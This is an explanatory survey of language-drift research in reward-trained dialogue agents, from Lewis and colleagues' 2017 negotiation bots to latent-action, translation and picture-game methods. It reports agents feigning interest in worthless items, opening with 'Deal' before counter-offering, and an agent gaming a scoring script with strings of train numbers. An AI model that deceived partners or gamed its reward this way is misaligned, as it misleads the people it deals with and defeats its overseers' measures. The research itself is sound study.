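# Language drift and negotiation research after Mike Lewis's Deal or No Deal agents

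## What the 2017 negotiation agents did and how their English changed

Language drift happens when a trained agent's language moves away from human usage in its grammar, its meaning or how people would understand it. It can happen when a program that learned to write by imitating people is then trained on a reward, such as points in a game, that doesn't depend on how well it writes. In *Deal or No Deal*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) described what became the best-known case. At Facebook AI Research, they trained neural networks to bargain in typed English, with each other and with people. Their paper is mostly about bargaining and gives the drift one sentence, but the drift makes little sense without the bargaining.

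### Dividing books, hats and balls

Two players see the same pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and have to split it by chatting. Each player also has a private list of values, which add up to 10 for the whole pool. Every item has some value for at least one player, and some items have value for both, so the players can't both score 10. In one dialogue that Lewis and colleagues print, the pool held a book, a hat and three balls. The human player's values were 3 for the book, 1 for the hat and 2 for each ball, and the program's were 6, 4 and 0. The program held out for the book and the hat and scored 10, and the person took the balls and scored 6.

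When one player declares a deal, both separately enter what they think the split is. If the entries conflict, both score zero. After ten turns the players may also give up, in which case both score zero.

The researchers gathered 5,808 such dialogues between pairs of people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, and about 80% ended in a deal.

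### Imitation first, then reward

Training began with supervised learning, in which the model learned to imitate the human dialogues. The network receives six numbers, which give the item counts and its own values for the items. It then reads a dialogue word by word, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the word the person wrote more probable. Another part of the network reads the finished dialogue and predicts who gets which items.

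The imitation model wrote fluent English but bargained poorly because it gave in too easily. The researchers therefore added a second training stage, self-play, in which a copy of the model learned by negotiating with the original.

The learning rule for this stage was REINFORCE, the basic version of the policy gradient, a family of methods that make the choices preceding a high reward more likely. The agent plays out a whole dialogue and collects its score $r$. Each word $x_t$ that the agent itself wrote then receives the credit

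$$R(x_t) = \gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the running average of past scores, $T$ is the length of the dialogue, and $\gamma$, set at 0.95, gives later words more credit than earlier ones. The update moves the parameters in the direction $R(x_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid \text{earlier words, goals})$, summed over the agent's words. When the credit is positive the word becomes more probable in that context, and when it is negative the word becomes less probable.

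Suppose the average so far is 5 and the agent closes a deal worth 8. The final word gets a credit of 3, and a word twenty places earlier gets about 1.1. If the deal had been worth 2, those credits would have been -3 and about -1.1.

### Why the words can move

The credit each word receives depends on the final score and the word's position, not on what the word contributed. In its announcement of the work, Facebook describes the reward as passing back through every word the agent output. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that policy gradient methods without a separate network to estimate the value of each step give every word in a sequence the same credit. The 2017 agents differ only in the discount for position. If an agent writes a clear offer followed by a stutter and gets a good deal, both the offer and the stutter become more probable.

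Grammar affects an agent's score only through the partner's reply. A fixed partner trained only on human dialogues gives some protection against language drift, because it will tend to answer strange strings erratically, which makes a deal harder to reach. The protection is partial, since a neural network may happen to concede in response to a string that no person would understand.

When both models learn, there is less to keep them using ordinary English. If one agent happens to write an odd phrase in a dialogue that ends well for both, the update makes the writer more likely to use that phrase and the reader more likely to give the same reply. After enough repetitions, the phrase can have a reliable effect on the other agent even if it would have none on a person. Neither agent earns any reward if they enter different splits, so both benefit from any signal that gets them to enter the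 same one, whether or not it is English. Some odd phrases may carry no message and have become more common only because they appeared in successful dialogues.

The network also generated its offers and its wording word by word with the same parameters, so rewarding a better offer inevitably changed the wording too. Later methods separate the two choices.

### What Lewis and colleagues reported

Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because updating the parameters of both agents "led to divergence from human language". They give no figures for this divergence and no sample of the altered language, and they don't say how quickly it appeared or whether the agents that used it got better deals.

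The best-known sample reached the public through journalists. In the transcript in Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), one bot keeps writing lines such as "i can i i everything else", and the other answers that balls "have zero to me to me to me", repeating "to me" to the end of the line. A laboratory spokesperson said that such conversations sometimes still ended in successful negotiations.

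Dhruv Batra, one of the paper's authors, thought of the agents' repetitive English as something like a code. In an interview quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes, he gave the example of an agent that repeats "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, similarly reads one of the transcript's lines as a claim to three items, with the rest left to the partner, and calls the shorthand efficient. The repetition may have been a code, but one transcript can't establish that, and in this one the second bot repeats almost the same long line whatever the first bot writes. A proper test would change the number of repetitions and see whether the partner's final split changed with it. Lewis and colleagues report no such test.

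In the summer of 2017 the press turned this into a story about alarmed engineers switching off machines that had invented a language. Kahn recalls the Telegraph's headline, "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted bots that could communicate with people, so it had stopped some experiments in which the bots did not use English words as people do, and had then changed the training.

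### The two safeguards

The first safeguard was the fixed partner. The second was to keep teaching the agent human English: after every four reinforcement updates the researchers made one supervised update on the human dialogues. That is a stronger pull than the ratio of four to one suggests. They capped the size of the gradient at 1.0 in both kinds of update, but used a learning rate of 0.5 for the supervised step and 0.1 for the others. So a single supervised step could move the parameters by up to 0.5, and four reinforcement steps together by up to 0.4. (These are ceilings. How far the steps really went, the paper doesn't record.)

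It is hard to tell which safeguard prevented the drift. The paper ties the drift to updating both agents. In a statement to Snopes, Lewis attributed it to the reward. He said that in some early experiments the team rewarded the agents only for reaching their goal, and that after thousands of conversations the agents were using words in ways that people wouldn't. Both explanations can be true. Separating them would take two runs that Lewis and colleagues don't report, one with the fixed partner and no supervised updates, and another with two learning agents and regular supervised updates.

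### How far the English moved with the safeguards on

The main figure for the safeguarded agent is perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is, on average, about the next word of human text. It is the $N$th root of the inverse of the probability that the model gives to a test text of $N$ words. Singh (2024), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, describes the result as a weighted average of the number of words that could come next. A perplexity of 5 therefore means that the model is about as unsure as if it were picking among five equally likely words, and a lower perplexity means that the model is closer to human language.

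The imitation model had a perplexity of 5.47 on the test dialogues. After reinforcement learning with both safeguards, its perplexity was 5.86, about 7% higher.

Perplexity has a close relative in KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log P(x)-\log Q(x)\right]$$

$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is how much more probable texts drawn from $P$ are under $P$ than under $Q$, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The order matters because it determines which distribution the texts come from. Lambert shows that supervised learning minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{model})$. Much of the later work on language models adds a penalty with the model first, which the 2017 agents did not have. This penalty is computed on the model's own sentences and depends on how probable they are under a reference model.

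The logarithm of perplexity equals $\mathrm{KL}(\text{human}\,\|\,\text{model})$ per word plus a constant, the unpredictability of human text itself. The rise from 5.47 to 5.86 therefore means that this divergence grew by about 0.07 per word, in natural logarithms. That increase is small, but perplexity is measured only on human sentences, so it is weak evidence of what the agent writes when left to itself. For example, a model could toss a coin before each dialogue and write like the imitation model on heads and gibberish throughout on tails. It would still give every human dialogue at least half the probability that the imitation model does. Over a dialogue of some 50 words, that would raise perplexity from 5.47 to no more than about 5.55, a smaller rise than Lewis and colleagues measured in an agent whose English was fine.

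By Lewis and his colleagues' account, the agents' English was fine. They told the people who tested the agents that they were negotiating with other people, and few seemed to notice otherwise. They also warned that the rise in perplexity does not necessarily mean worse language, since it may reflect different strategic decisions about what to say. An agent that has learned to refuse bad offers will assign a lower probability to a human's "ok, deal", so its perplexity rises even though its English is unchanged.

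Another of their measurements supports this reading. They had the models rank 2,083 human messages at each turn and recorded the rank of the one the person actually sent. The average rank was 521.8 for the imitation model and 517.6 after reinforcement learning, so on this measure the trained agent was, if anything, slightly closer to people. The large jump, to 844.1, came from a planning method that changed only how the imitation model picked its messages and left its parameters untouched, so the model's command of English can't have changed.

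### Bargaining with people

The planning method is called rollouts. Before each turn, the model drafts ten candidate messages. For each one, it simulates the rest of the dialogue five times, writing both sides itself, and then it sends the message with the best average outcome. Lewis and colleagues tested both the imitation model and the agent trained by reinforcement with and without rollouts.

| Agent | Score in agreed deals, agent vs. person | Score over all dialogues, agent vs. person | Agreement with people | Agreement with the imitation model |
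|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.2 vs. 7.6 | 4.7 vs. 5.8 | 76.5% | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.4 vs. 7.5 | 4.3 vs. 5.0 | 67.3% | 89.9% |
| Rollouts | 7.1 vs. 7.4 | 5.2 vs. 5.4 | 72.1% | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning and rollouts | 8.0 vs. 7.1 | 4.6 vs. 4.2 | 57.2% | 94.4% |

The agent that combined reinforcement learning with rollouts outscored its human partners by 8.0 to 7.1 when they reached a deal. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of dialogues, against 76.5% for the imitation model. With failed negotiations counted as zero, it averaged 4.6, just below the imitation model's 4.7. It still outscored its human partners, mostly because they did worse too. The paper's claim that reinforcement learning beats imitation in negotiations with humans holds for agreed deals but not for the average over all dialogues, where the agent that used rollouts without reinforcement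 learning did best.

Lewis and colleagues attributed the failures to the simulated partner, which gives in more easily than people do. The combined agent bargained hard, sometimes by feigning interest in an item worthless to it so it could concede that item later. Often it rephrased the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the imitation model, and the last column of the table shows that tougher agents reached agreement with that model more often. People often walked away with nothing rather than yield to an opponent that wouldn't compromise.

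They were particularly annoyed when the combined agent opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. Lewis and colleagues suggest that this habit comes from the human dialogues, where a message that begins with "I agree" usually comes near the end and the partner seldom goes on haggling after it. A model trained on those dialogues will therefore tend to accept whatever follows the words, and an agent that practises against such a model can learn to use them to get its offers accepted. The messages are still grammatical, ordinary English, but "Deal" no longer means that the agent has accepted an offer.

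## Separating the choice of a move from the choice of words, 2017 to 2019

By December 2017, two of the Facebook researchers had a more direct remedy for the drift than a fixed partner and regular supervised training on English. In *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, Yarats and Lewis (2018) split the network and let reinforcement learning change only the part that decides what to offer.

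### A code for what a message does

The split needs some way to represent a message apart from its words. For each pool of books, hats and balls, Yarats and Lewis gave the model 50 codes, whose meanings nobody defined by hand. During training the model tries every code on a human message and keeps the one that best predicts what happened next:

$$z_t^*=\arg\max_z\ \log\big[\,p(x_{t+1},a_t\mid z,\,z_{0:t-1})\;p(z\mid x_t)\,\big]$$

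Here $x_t$ is the message, $x_{t+1}$ is the reply, and $z_{0:t-1}$ are the codes of the earlier messages. A separate network estimates $a_t$, the deal the players would probably make if they stopped talking at that point. The factor $p(z\mid x_t)$ makes the code depend on the message. Because the prediction can use only the codes and the pool, a code has to carry whatever in the message matters for the bargaining. With two books, a hat and two balls in the pool, one code produced both "i want the hat" and "i need the hat . you can have all the books and the balls".

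Two more networks then learn to use the codes. The first picks a code based on the dialogue and the agent's private values. The second turns the code into a sentence, using the earlier messages as context. The second network does not receive the agent's values, so it relies on the code to determine what to request. Reinforcement learning updates the first network but not the second.

Before any reinforcement learning, this model had a perplexity of 5.24 on human dialogues, compared with 5.47 for a word-by-word model like the one from 2017. The codes don't explain that gain, since a similar layered network without them reached 5.21. But they did help the bargaining, as the model with codes averaged 6.75 points against the word-by-word model, which averaged 5.33 against a copy of itself. When Yarats and Lewis dropped the separate stage that learns codes from their consequences, the score fell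 to 4.68.

They then compared reinforcement learning on all the parameters, with and without supervised updates mixed in, to reinforcement learning on only the part of the model that picks the code. Training all the parameters could reach high rewards but worsened perplexity. Training only the part that picks the code raised the reward while perplexity stayed low.

The evidence from people is weaker. In 1,415 dialogues on Mechanical Turk, workers negotiated with one of the models or with another person and rated their partner's language from 1 to 5. Reinforcement learning raised the coded agent's score from 5.42 to 6.26, while its language rating fell from 3.68 to 3.60. The word-by-word agent's score rose from 5.30 to 6.01, and its rating fell from 3.56 to 3.52. People rated each other at 3.85. The coded agent's language was rated slightly better than the word-by-word agent's both before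 and after reinforcement learning, but its rating fell no less. The count of repeated messages is more persuasive. The agent with the trained code-picker repeated itself in 1% of dialogues, compared with 12% for an agent trained on all its parameters with supervised updates.

Some agents still wrote "Okay deal" and then proposed a different deal, but only when they used rollouts, the planning method from 2017. Freezing the writing network can't prevent this, because each sentence is good English by itself.

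### Following one offer through He and colleagues' system

*Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2018) made the same separation with codes that a person can read. The Stanford team also wanted richer language than requests for hats and balls, so they collected a new dataset, CraigslistBargain. They took 1,402 real advertisements from the San Francisco Bay Area pages of Craigslist, a site for second-hand goods and housing, and paid pairs of Mechanical Turk workers to haggle over the prices. Both sides saw the listing price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it. The 6,682 dialogues average 9.2 turns of 15.5 words, about twice as many words per turn as in *Deal or No Deal*. Workers embellished, offered free delivery and appealed to sympathy.

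In one dialogue, a buyer with a target of $192 was negotiating for a ten-year-old television listed at $275. After some questions about scratches, the buyer said $275 was a little high for a set that old, asked for a lower price and ended with "How about 150?" A program playing the seller would handle this message in three steps.

A parser first reduces the message to a coarse dialogue act, a short code for the move. It searches for prices and key phrases, then applies the first matching rule from an ordered, hand-written list. The message contains the numbers 275, 10 and 150. A number without a dollar sign counts as a price only if its neighbouring words also appear next to prices in the training data, so the parser can ignore the 10 in "10 year old TV". The result is propose(price=150), which leaves out the complaint about the television's age.

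Next, a neural network called the manager chooses the reply's act. It takes as input the scenario and the sequence of acts so far (greet, greet, inquire, inform, propose), but none of the words. It uses prices rescaled so that, for a seller, 1 is the listing price and 0 is 70% of it, here $192.50. The buyer's $150 therefore becomes -0.52. The human seller in this dialogue countered with $245, which is 0.64 on that scale. If the manager makes the same choice, it outputs counter(price=245).

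A generator then chooses the words from a database of sentences that people wrote in the training dialogues, with the prices blanked out, so that "How about $150?" becomes "How about [price]?" It retrieves sentences that made a counter-offer in answer to a proposal and ranks them by how similar the message before each one is to the buyer's. It samples one from the top of the list, favouring those to which a simple language model gives a higher probability, and fills in the price, $245.

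Reinforcement learning changes only the manager. It again uses REINFORCE against a fixed imitation model, but now rewards choices of dialogue acts and prices. Every sentence the agent uses was still written by a person, so the grammar cannot drift.

He and colleagues trained separate agents for three rewards: their own utility, fairness between the two sides, and the length of the conversation. With listing price $\ell$, buyer's target $b$ and sale price $p$, the utilities are

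$$m=\frac{\ell+b}{2},\qquad U_{\text{buyer}}(p)=\frac{m-p}{m-b},\qquad U_{\text{seller}}(p)=-U_{\text{buyer}}(p)$$

The television sold for $225. The midpoint $m$ is $233.50, so the buyer's utility is 8.5/41.5, or about +0.20, and the seller's is about -0.20. The seller also agreed to deliver the set, but the formula does not include this. A failed negotiation gives the agent -1, the same as a sale at the other side's ideal price, so the agent never gains by walking away from a price between the two sides' ideal prices.

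### How people rated the agents

He He and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers chat with nine systems, or with each other, and then rate from 1 to 5 whether their partner had behaved like a reasonable human. The word-level systems choose every word with a neural network and closely resemble the 2017 agents.

| Agent | Human-likeness, Craigslist | Agreement, Craigslist | Human-likeness, Deal or No Deal | Agreement, Deal or No Deal |
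|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.3 | 91% | 4.6 | 78% |
| Imitation, words | 3.0 | 75% | 3.8 | 70% |
| Imitation, acts | 3.3 | 84% | 3.2 | 67% |
| Imitation, acts, hand-written bargaining rules | 3.6 | 75% | 4.2 | 72% |
| Utility reward, words | 1.7 | 31% | 1.7 | 33% |
| Utility reward, acts | 2.8 | 22% | 2.8 | 38% |
| Fairness reward, words | 1.8 | 75% | 3.2 | 79% |
| Fairness reward, acts | 3.0 | 68% | 3.5 | 77% |
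| Length reward, words | 1.9 | 85% | 1.6 | 48% |
| Length reward, acts | 3.0 | 40% | 2.5 | 54% |

On Craigslist, reinforcement learning made the word-level agents repeat a few sentences. The utility agent's three most frequent sentences made up 81.6% of what it wrote, and the figure was 100% for both the fairness agent and the length agent. The utility agent nearly always opened with "i can pick it up" and then offered its target price. The length agent told a person selling a fitness tracker, more than once, that it was "in good condition condition". The act-based agents were less human-like than people, but they wrote sensible sentences and developed different strategies for different rewards. The act-based length agent learned to ask questions, which made up 42.4% of its messages as a buyer, against 30.2% for the other models.

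These word-level agents practised against a fixed partner but had none of the supervised updates that kept Lewis and colleagues' word-level training close to English. This is one of the runs missing from the 2017 paper, and the result suggests that a fixed partner isn't enough by itself to prevent drift. He and colleagues therefore showed that acts beat word-level training without supervised updates, but they didn't show that word-level training must degenerate.

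The language didn't always degenerate, even without the updates. On *Deal or No Deal*, the word-level agent with the fairness reward made mostly reasonable offers, and people accepted them quickly. The agent had little chance to repeat itself when a fair deal closed in four turns, and He and colleagues judged the conversations natural.

The act-based utility agent had a different problem. It reached agreement in only 22% of Craigslist dialogues. When it did close a deal, it got its ideal price, for an average utility of 1.00. If each failure counts as -1, as it did in training, its average utility with people was about -0.56, compared with about -0.11 for the act-based imitation agent from which its training started. Measured by the reward used in training, reinforcement learning had made the agent much worse at dealing with people.

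Like Lewis and colleagues in 2017, He and colleagues blame a simulated partner that gives in more easily than people do. Separating moves from words does not fix this, because the manager can learn to exploit the partner model's weak bargaining just as well through dialogue acts.

In *CHAI*, Verma, Fu and colleagues (2022) retested the agents as sellers against five simulated buyers, with 200 negotiations per pairing. The utility agent reached a deal in 1%, 0% and 11% of negotiations with three buyers and in every negotiation with the other two, for a mean of 42.4%. The fairness and length agents, built from the same parts, averaged 72.8% and 80.4%, so most of the utility agent's rigidity seems to come from its reward.

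Verma and colleagues also had 16 people negotiate with the utility agent, who rated its human-likeness at only 2.13 out of 5. Retrieval protects the grammar of each sentence much better than its relevance. When a buyer asked how much the utilities cost per month, the agent answered "yes they are", which a person had originally written in reply to a different question. The dialogue act records that the buyer asked a question but not what the question was, and in this case the generator's comparison of contexts failed to make up for the missing information.

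### Why hand-written bargaining rules helped

The most human-like program on both tasks used no reinforcement learning. It learned from the human dialogues which kind of act should come next, and rules filled in the details. On Craigslist it responded to a disagreement over price by splitting the difference, and it accepted any offer no worse than its bottom line. On *Deal or No Deal* it estimated what the partner valued and gave up the item worth least to itself relative to its worth to the partner. When negotiating with people, it averaged a utility of 0.23 in Craigslist deals and closed 75% of its negotiations.

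The rules made the agent concede, which it had not learned to do through self-play. An agent has no reason to learn to make concessions if its practice partner gives in, but people expect them. In *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021) examined sequences of offers from seven real settings, including used cars, injury claims and auto rickshaw rides, and found that people favour offers halfway between the two most recent ones. The program built by He and colleagues already included much the same rule.

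Readable acts make it easy to write a rule into an agent, but choosing a good rule requires knowing how people bargain, and a bad one can prevent nearly all agreements. Yang, Chen and Narasimhan (2020), in *Improving Dialog Systems for Negotiation with Personality Modeling*, used the same division into parser, manager and generator, and tested an agent with a rule that it could accept only deals meeting 70% of its target. Against a mix of simulated opponents, that agent reached agreement in 0.9% of dialogues, compared with 47% for an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

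### Learning the acts from data

Hand-written acts also tie a system to its task, since a parser written for selling used televisions does not work for booking train tickets. Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, replaced the acts with latent actions, codes that the model learns from unlabelled dialogues. Yarats and Lewis had 50 codes per pool, whereas the best version of the latent-action model on *Deal or No Deal* describes each message with ten variables of twenty values each, which gives $20^{10}$, or about ten trillion, combinations.

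An encoder samples a latent action $z$ given the dialogue so far, $c$, and a decoder writes the message from $z$. Both first learn by imitating human replies. A small penalty, the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to a uniform one, discourages the encoder from always choosing the same few actions. Without the penalty, the encoder's choices varied too little for exploration during reinforcement learning, and the best reward dropped from 7.27 to 4.23.

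The reinforcement stage then freezes the decoder and applies REINFORCE to the latent actions only:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z_t\mid c_t)\Big]$$

An agent that writes four messages of eight words now has four choices to credit instead of 32.

Seven years later, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLiD*, worked out what the extra credit does in language-model agents that choose from a menu of actions. If a model writes text $y$ and the text amounts to action $a$ in situation $x$, the gradient splits exactly in two:

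$$\nabla\log p(y\mid x)=\nabla\log \pi(a\mid x)+\nabla\log p(y\mid x,a)$$

The term $\nabla\log \pi(a\mid x)$ concerns the action, and $\nabla\log p(y\mid x,a)$ concerns its wording. When the reward depends only on the action, the wording term averages to zero and only adds noise. This noise can be large. In a small grid game, before weighting by reward, wording accounted for 71% of the gradient's mean squared size when the model wrote just an answer, and 97% when it first wrote a 30-word rationale. But a negotiating partner may also respond to the wording. The wording term then no longer has to average to zero, and training can push the language steadily in whatever direction the partner rewards.

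To compare methods that trade language for reward, Zhao and colleagues drew a curve. At checkpoints during training they recorded the model's perplexity on human dialogues, $p_i$, and its average reward, $R_i$. The curve gives the best reward available at each perplexity limit $x$:

$$y(x)=\max_i R_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_i<x$$

Suppose three checkpoints have perplexities of 5.4, 6.0 and 8.0 and rewards of 4, 6 and 7.5. At a perplexity limit of 6.5, the curve's value is 6, the reward of the second checkpoint, because the third exceeds the limit. Zhao and colleagues present the measure as new, though Yarats and Lewis had already plotted the reward of the best model under each perplexity limit. The measure prevents a method from ranking first on reward alone after its English has collapsed, but, like perplexity, it gives little information about the sentences the model writes.

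On *Deal or No Deal*, Zhao and colleagues gave the word-level agent the 2017 safeguard, one supervised update for every four reinforcement updates:

| Agent | Perplexity | Reward | Agreement | Different messages used in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, imitation only | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Latent actions, imitation only | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Words, reinforcement with supervised updates | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
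| Latent actions, reinforcement | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

He and colleagues hadn't run this fairer test. The word-level agent earned slightly more reward but used only five different messages, because it had learned to repeat the same demand until the simulated partner gave in. The latent-action agent came close to that reward with 202 different messages and a much smaller rise in perplexity.

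The safeguard had worked far better in 2017, when perplexity rose by only about 7%. Zhao and colleagues don't explain the difference. They used a different network and learning rate, and may also have trained their agent further towards reward. Whatever the cause, a four-to-one ratio doesn't guarantee a particular amount of drift.

They plot a curve for the word-level agent without supervised updates on this task, but give no figures. They give figures for MultiWoz, a collection of human dialogues about services such as train booking, where the reward was the share of dialogues in which the model supplied everything the user had asked for. Word-level training without supervised updates raised that share from 61% to 79%, but perplexity rose from 3.98 to 17.11. BLEU, which here measures overlap with the human reply on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 18.9 to 1.4. The agent had learned to string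 together train numbers, places and days, which the scoring script counted as supplying the requested information. Latent actions also reached 79%, with perplexity at 5.22 and BLEU at 12.8. One supervised update per hundred improved the word-level agent's language but limited its reward.

Zhao and colleagues did not run tests with people, so it is unknown whether a human partner would have found the 202 messages any more reasonable. They also found that freezing the decoder gave only limited protection, because training was unstable when the latent actions were continuous instead of discrete. They suspect that reinforcement learning moved into regions of the latent space that imitation training had not covered, where the decoder's output is unconstrained.

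Researchers have since used discrete codes with much larger models. In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, Li, Lang and colleagues (2026) applied them to models that discuss images, with 128 codes and a frozen text generator. Averaged over their settings, this method scored 4% higher than word-level reinforcement learning, as rated by a language model. But their agent picks a new code for every word or word fragment, so a code no longer stands for a whole move in the conversation.

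## Measuring and restraining drift in translation and picture games, 2019 and 2020

Dialogue acts and latent actions keep the reward from changing the wording. Other researchers let the reward change every word and looked for ways to prevent the language from drifting during training. Translation is a better setting for this than bargaining, because a human translation shows what the sentence should have been, while a negotiation has no such reference.

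### A translation game with English in the middle

In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) linked two translation programs. The first translates French sentences into English, and the second translates them into German using only that English. They first trained both programs to translate using TED talks, then trained them together on Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages.

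During this practice, the German translator learned to reproduce the human German caption from whatever message it received. The English translator learned through REINFORCE, and its reward was the log-probability that the German translator assigned to that caption. This reward does not require the message to be in English.

The human English captions are not used during practice, so the BLEU score of the agents' English messages against them can measure drift. The BLEU score of the German measures success at the task. Lee and colleagues also limited each message to the length of the French sentence. Without this limit, the agents kept repeating words, and the extra length alone would have lowered the BLEU score.

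They then tried two additions to the reward. With both in place, the reward for an English message $m$ is

$$R=\log p_B(\text{German}\mid m)+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(m)+\beta_G\log p_G(\text{image}\mid m)$$

The first term is the original reward, where $B$ is the German translator. The second comes from a separate language model and is higher when $m$ is plausible English. The third comes from a model that matches captions to photographs and is higher when $m$ fits the photograph. The weights $\beta_{LM}$ and $\beta_G$ set how much the second and third terms count.

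| Training after the TED talks | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| German translator only | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Both, original reward | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both, with images | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both, with language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both, with language model and images | 23.65 | 27.87 |

The original reward cut the English score by about 15 points and raised the German score by about eight. Training only the German translator raised the German score by six points without any drift.

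The language model, trained here on Wikipedia articles from the WikiText collection, restored about nine of the lost points, and the images added two more. The gain from images is less certain because scores varied by one to two points between runs, although a significance test on individual sentences supported it. The kind of training text also mattered, as a language model trained on photograph captions raised the English score back to 25.05 without any images.

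Both additions also improved the German. Restricting messages can't raise the best score two agents could reach, so the agents trained on the original reward must have settled on a poor code. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that limiting drift in reasoning models also limits their expected reward, but that limit doesn't lower the scores of agents that would have fallen short of it anyway.

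### What the language model could not repair

When a human translation contained the word "to", the agent trained on the original reward also used it 22% of the time. The language model raised this to 55%. But the figure for nouns barely changed, from 38% to 39%, and the one for adjectives fell from 32% to 21%. Adding images raised the figures to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives.

One caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The original reward produced "a old teaching black watching on the table", with the last word repeated several times. Adding the language model produced "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is nearly grammatical but omits the jacket's colour. Adding images as well restored the colour.

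A word could also acquire a new meaning. One pair of agents trained on the original reward used "punk" for "child". Given a French sentence about a child sitting on a rock, the first agent wrote "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the second correctly wrote in German that a child was sitting on a rock. No training text used "punk" in this way, yet the agent did so for 15 of the 35 test captions whose human English version contained "child". The French input and German output make the code visible here, unlike in the 2017 transcripts. Lee and colleagues found a few such substitutions with the language model in place, and none once they added images.

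### Alternating reward with imitation

Lee and colleagues' remedy needs photographs, which many tasks don't have. The supervised updates of 2017 need only human dialogues. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues studied this approach, which they call supervised self-play, in *On the Interaction between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication* (2020). They found that agents should imitate human language first and practise for reward afterwards, since agents that start with reward invent a code they must later unlearn. In an image-description game, each block of self-play usually made the agents worse at the human language, and the next block of imitation more than made up the loss.

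In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) tested supervised self-play on translation, which its developers had not done. In their version of the game, English BLEU started at 29.39 and fell to 14.5 when agents trained on reward alone. Supervised self-play with equal weight on imitation and reward kept English BLEU at 29.73, with German BLEU at 27.35. Cutting the imitation weight to a tenth lowered English to 19.16, while raising it fivefold brought English to 30.84 but German to only 24.64.

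Lu and colleagues' own method, seeded iterated learning, uses no human text after the initial training. It repeats a loop:

1. Copy the current agent, the "student", to make a "teacher".
2. Train the teacher for reward with its partner, for about 4,000 steps.
3. Have the teacher translate a set of French sentences into English.
4. Train the student to imitate those translations for only about 200 steps, then let the German translator adapt to the student.

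The brief imitation acts as a filter, since a student picks up the regular parts of a language sooner than its oddities. After most rounds, a separate language model assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's. The German score rose from 15.68 to 28.29, while the English score stayed at 29.4. When Lu and colleagues stopped the loop and continued with reward alone, the English score dropped sharply.

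In longer runs reported in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), the English of agents trained with supervised self-play collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps. Seeded iterated learning avoided the collapse, but its agents gave much lower probabilities to real human translations. A method combining the two adds imitation of human text to the teacher's training. It avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English BLEU of the methods, and its German was about as good. It gave human translations higher probabilities than seeded iterated learning did, but lower ones than supervised self-play did.

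The English may have collapsed because the imitation and reward updates conflicted. The human text came from talks and the task from photograph captions. The two gradients began to point in opposite directions at about the time of the collapse, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Describing one of two pictures

BLEU measures how closely a message resembles a human one, but not whether a person would understand it. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) tested understanding with human listeners in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*. In their game, a speaker and a listener see the same two cartoon scenes, often featuring two children called Mike and Jenny, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends a sentence, and both players get a reward of 1 if the listener picks the target and -1 if not.

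The DeepMind researchers had human captions for the scenes but no examples of people playing the game. A captioner trained on them can describe the target, but it does not see the other picture, so its sentence may fit both. Lazaridou and colleagues compared four ways to use the reward:

- **Reward only.** The speaker starts without any English and learns to send strings of symbols from a vocabulary of 100.
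- **Fine-tuning.** The captioner keeps learning, now from the reward, with or without a KL penalty.
- **Multi-task training.** The speaker learns from the reward and from human captions at the same time.
- **Reranking.** The captioner stays fixed and proposes 20 sentences, and a second model learns from the reward which one to send.

The KL penalty charges the speaker for moving away from the original captioner. In its usual form, with $\pi$ for the speaker being trained and $\pi_0$ for the original, training maximises

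$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\left[r(m)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_0(m)}\right]$$

The average of the logarithm is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Lazaridou and colleagues used, and the speaker writes a sentence with probability 0.2. If the captioner gives that sentence a probability of 0.01, the penalty is 0.3, which the reward for a correct guess easily outweighs. If the captioner gives it a probability of one in a trillion, the penalty is 2.6, which is more than the difference in reward between a right and a wrong guess.

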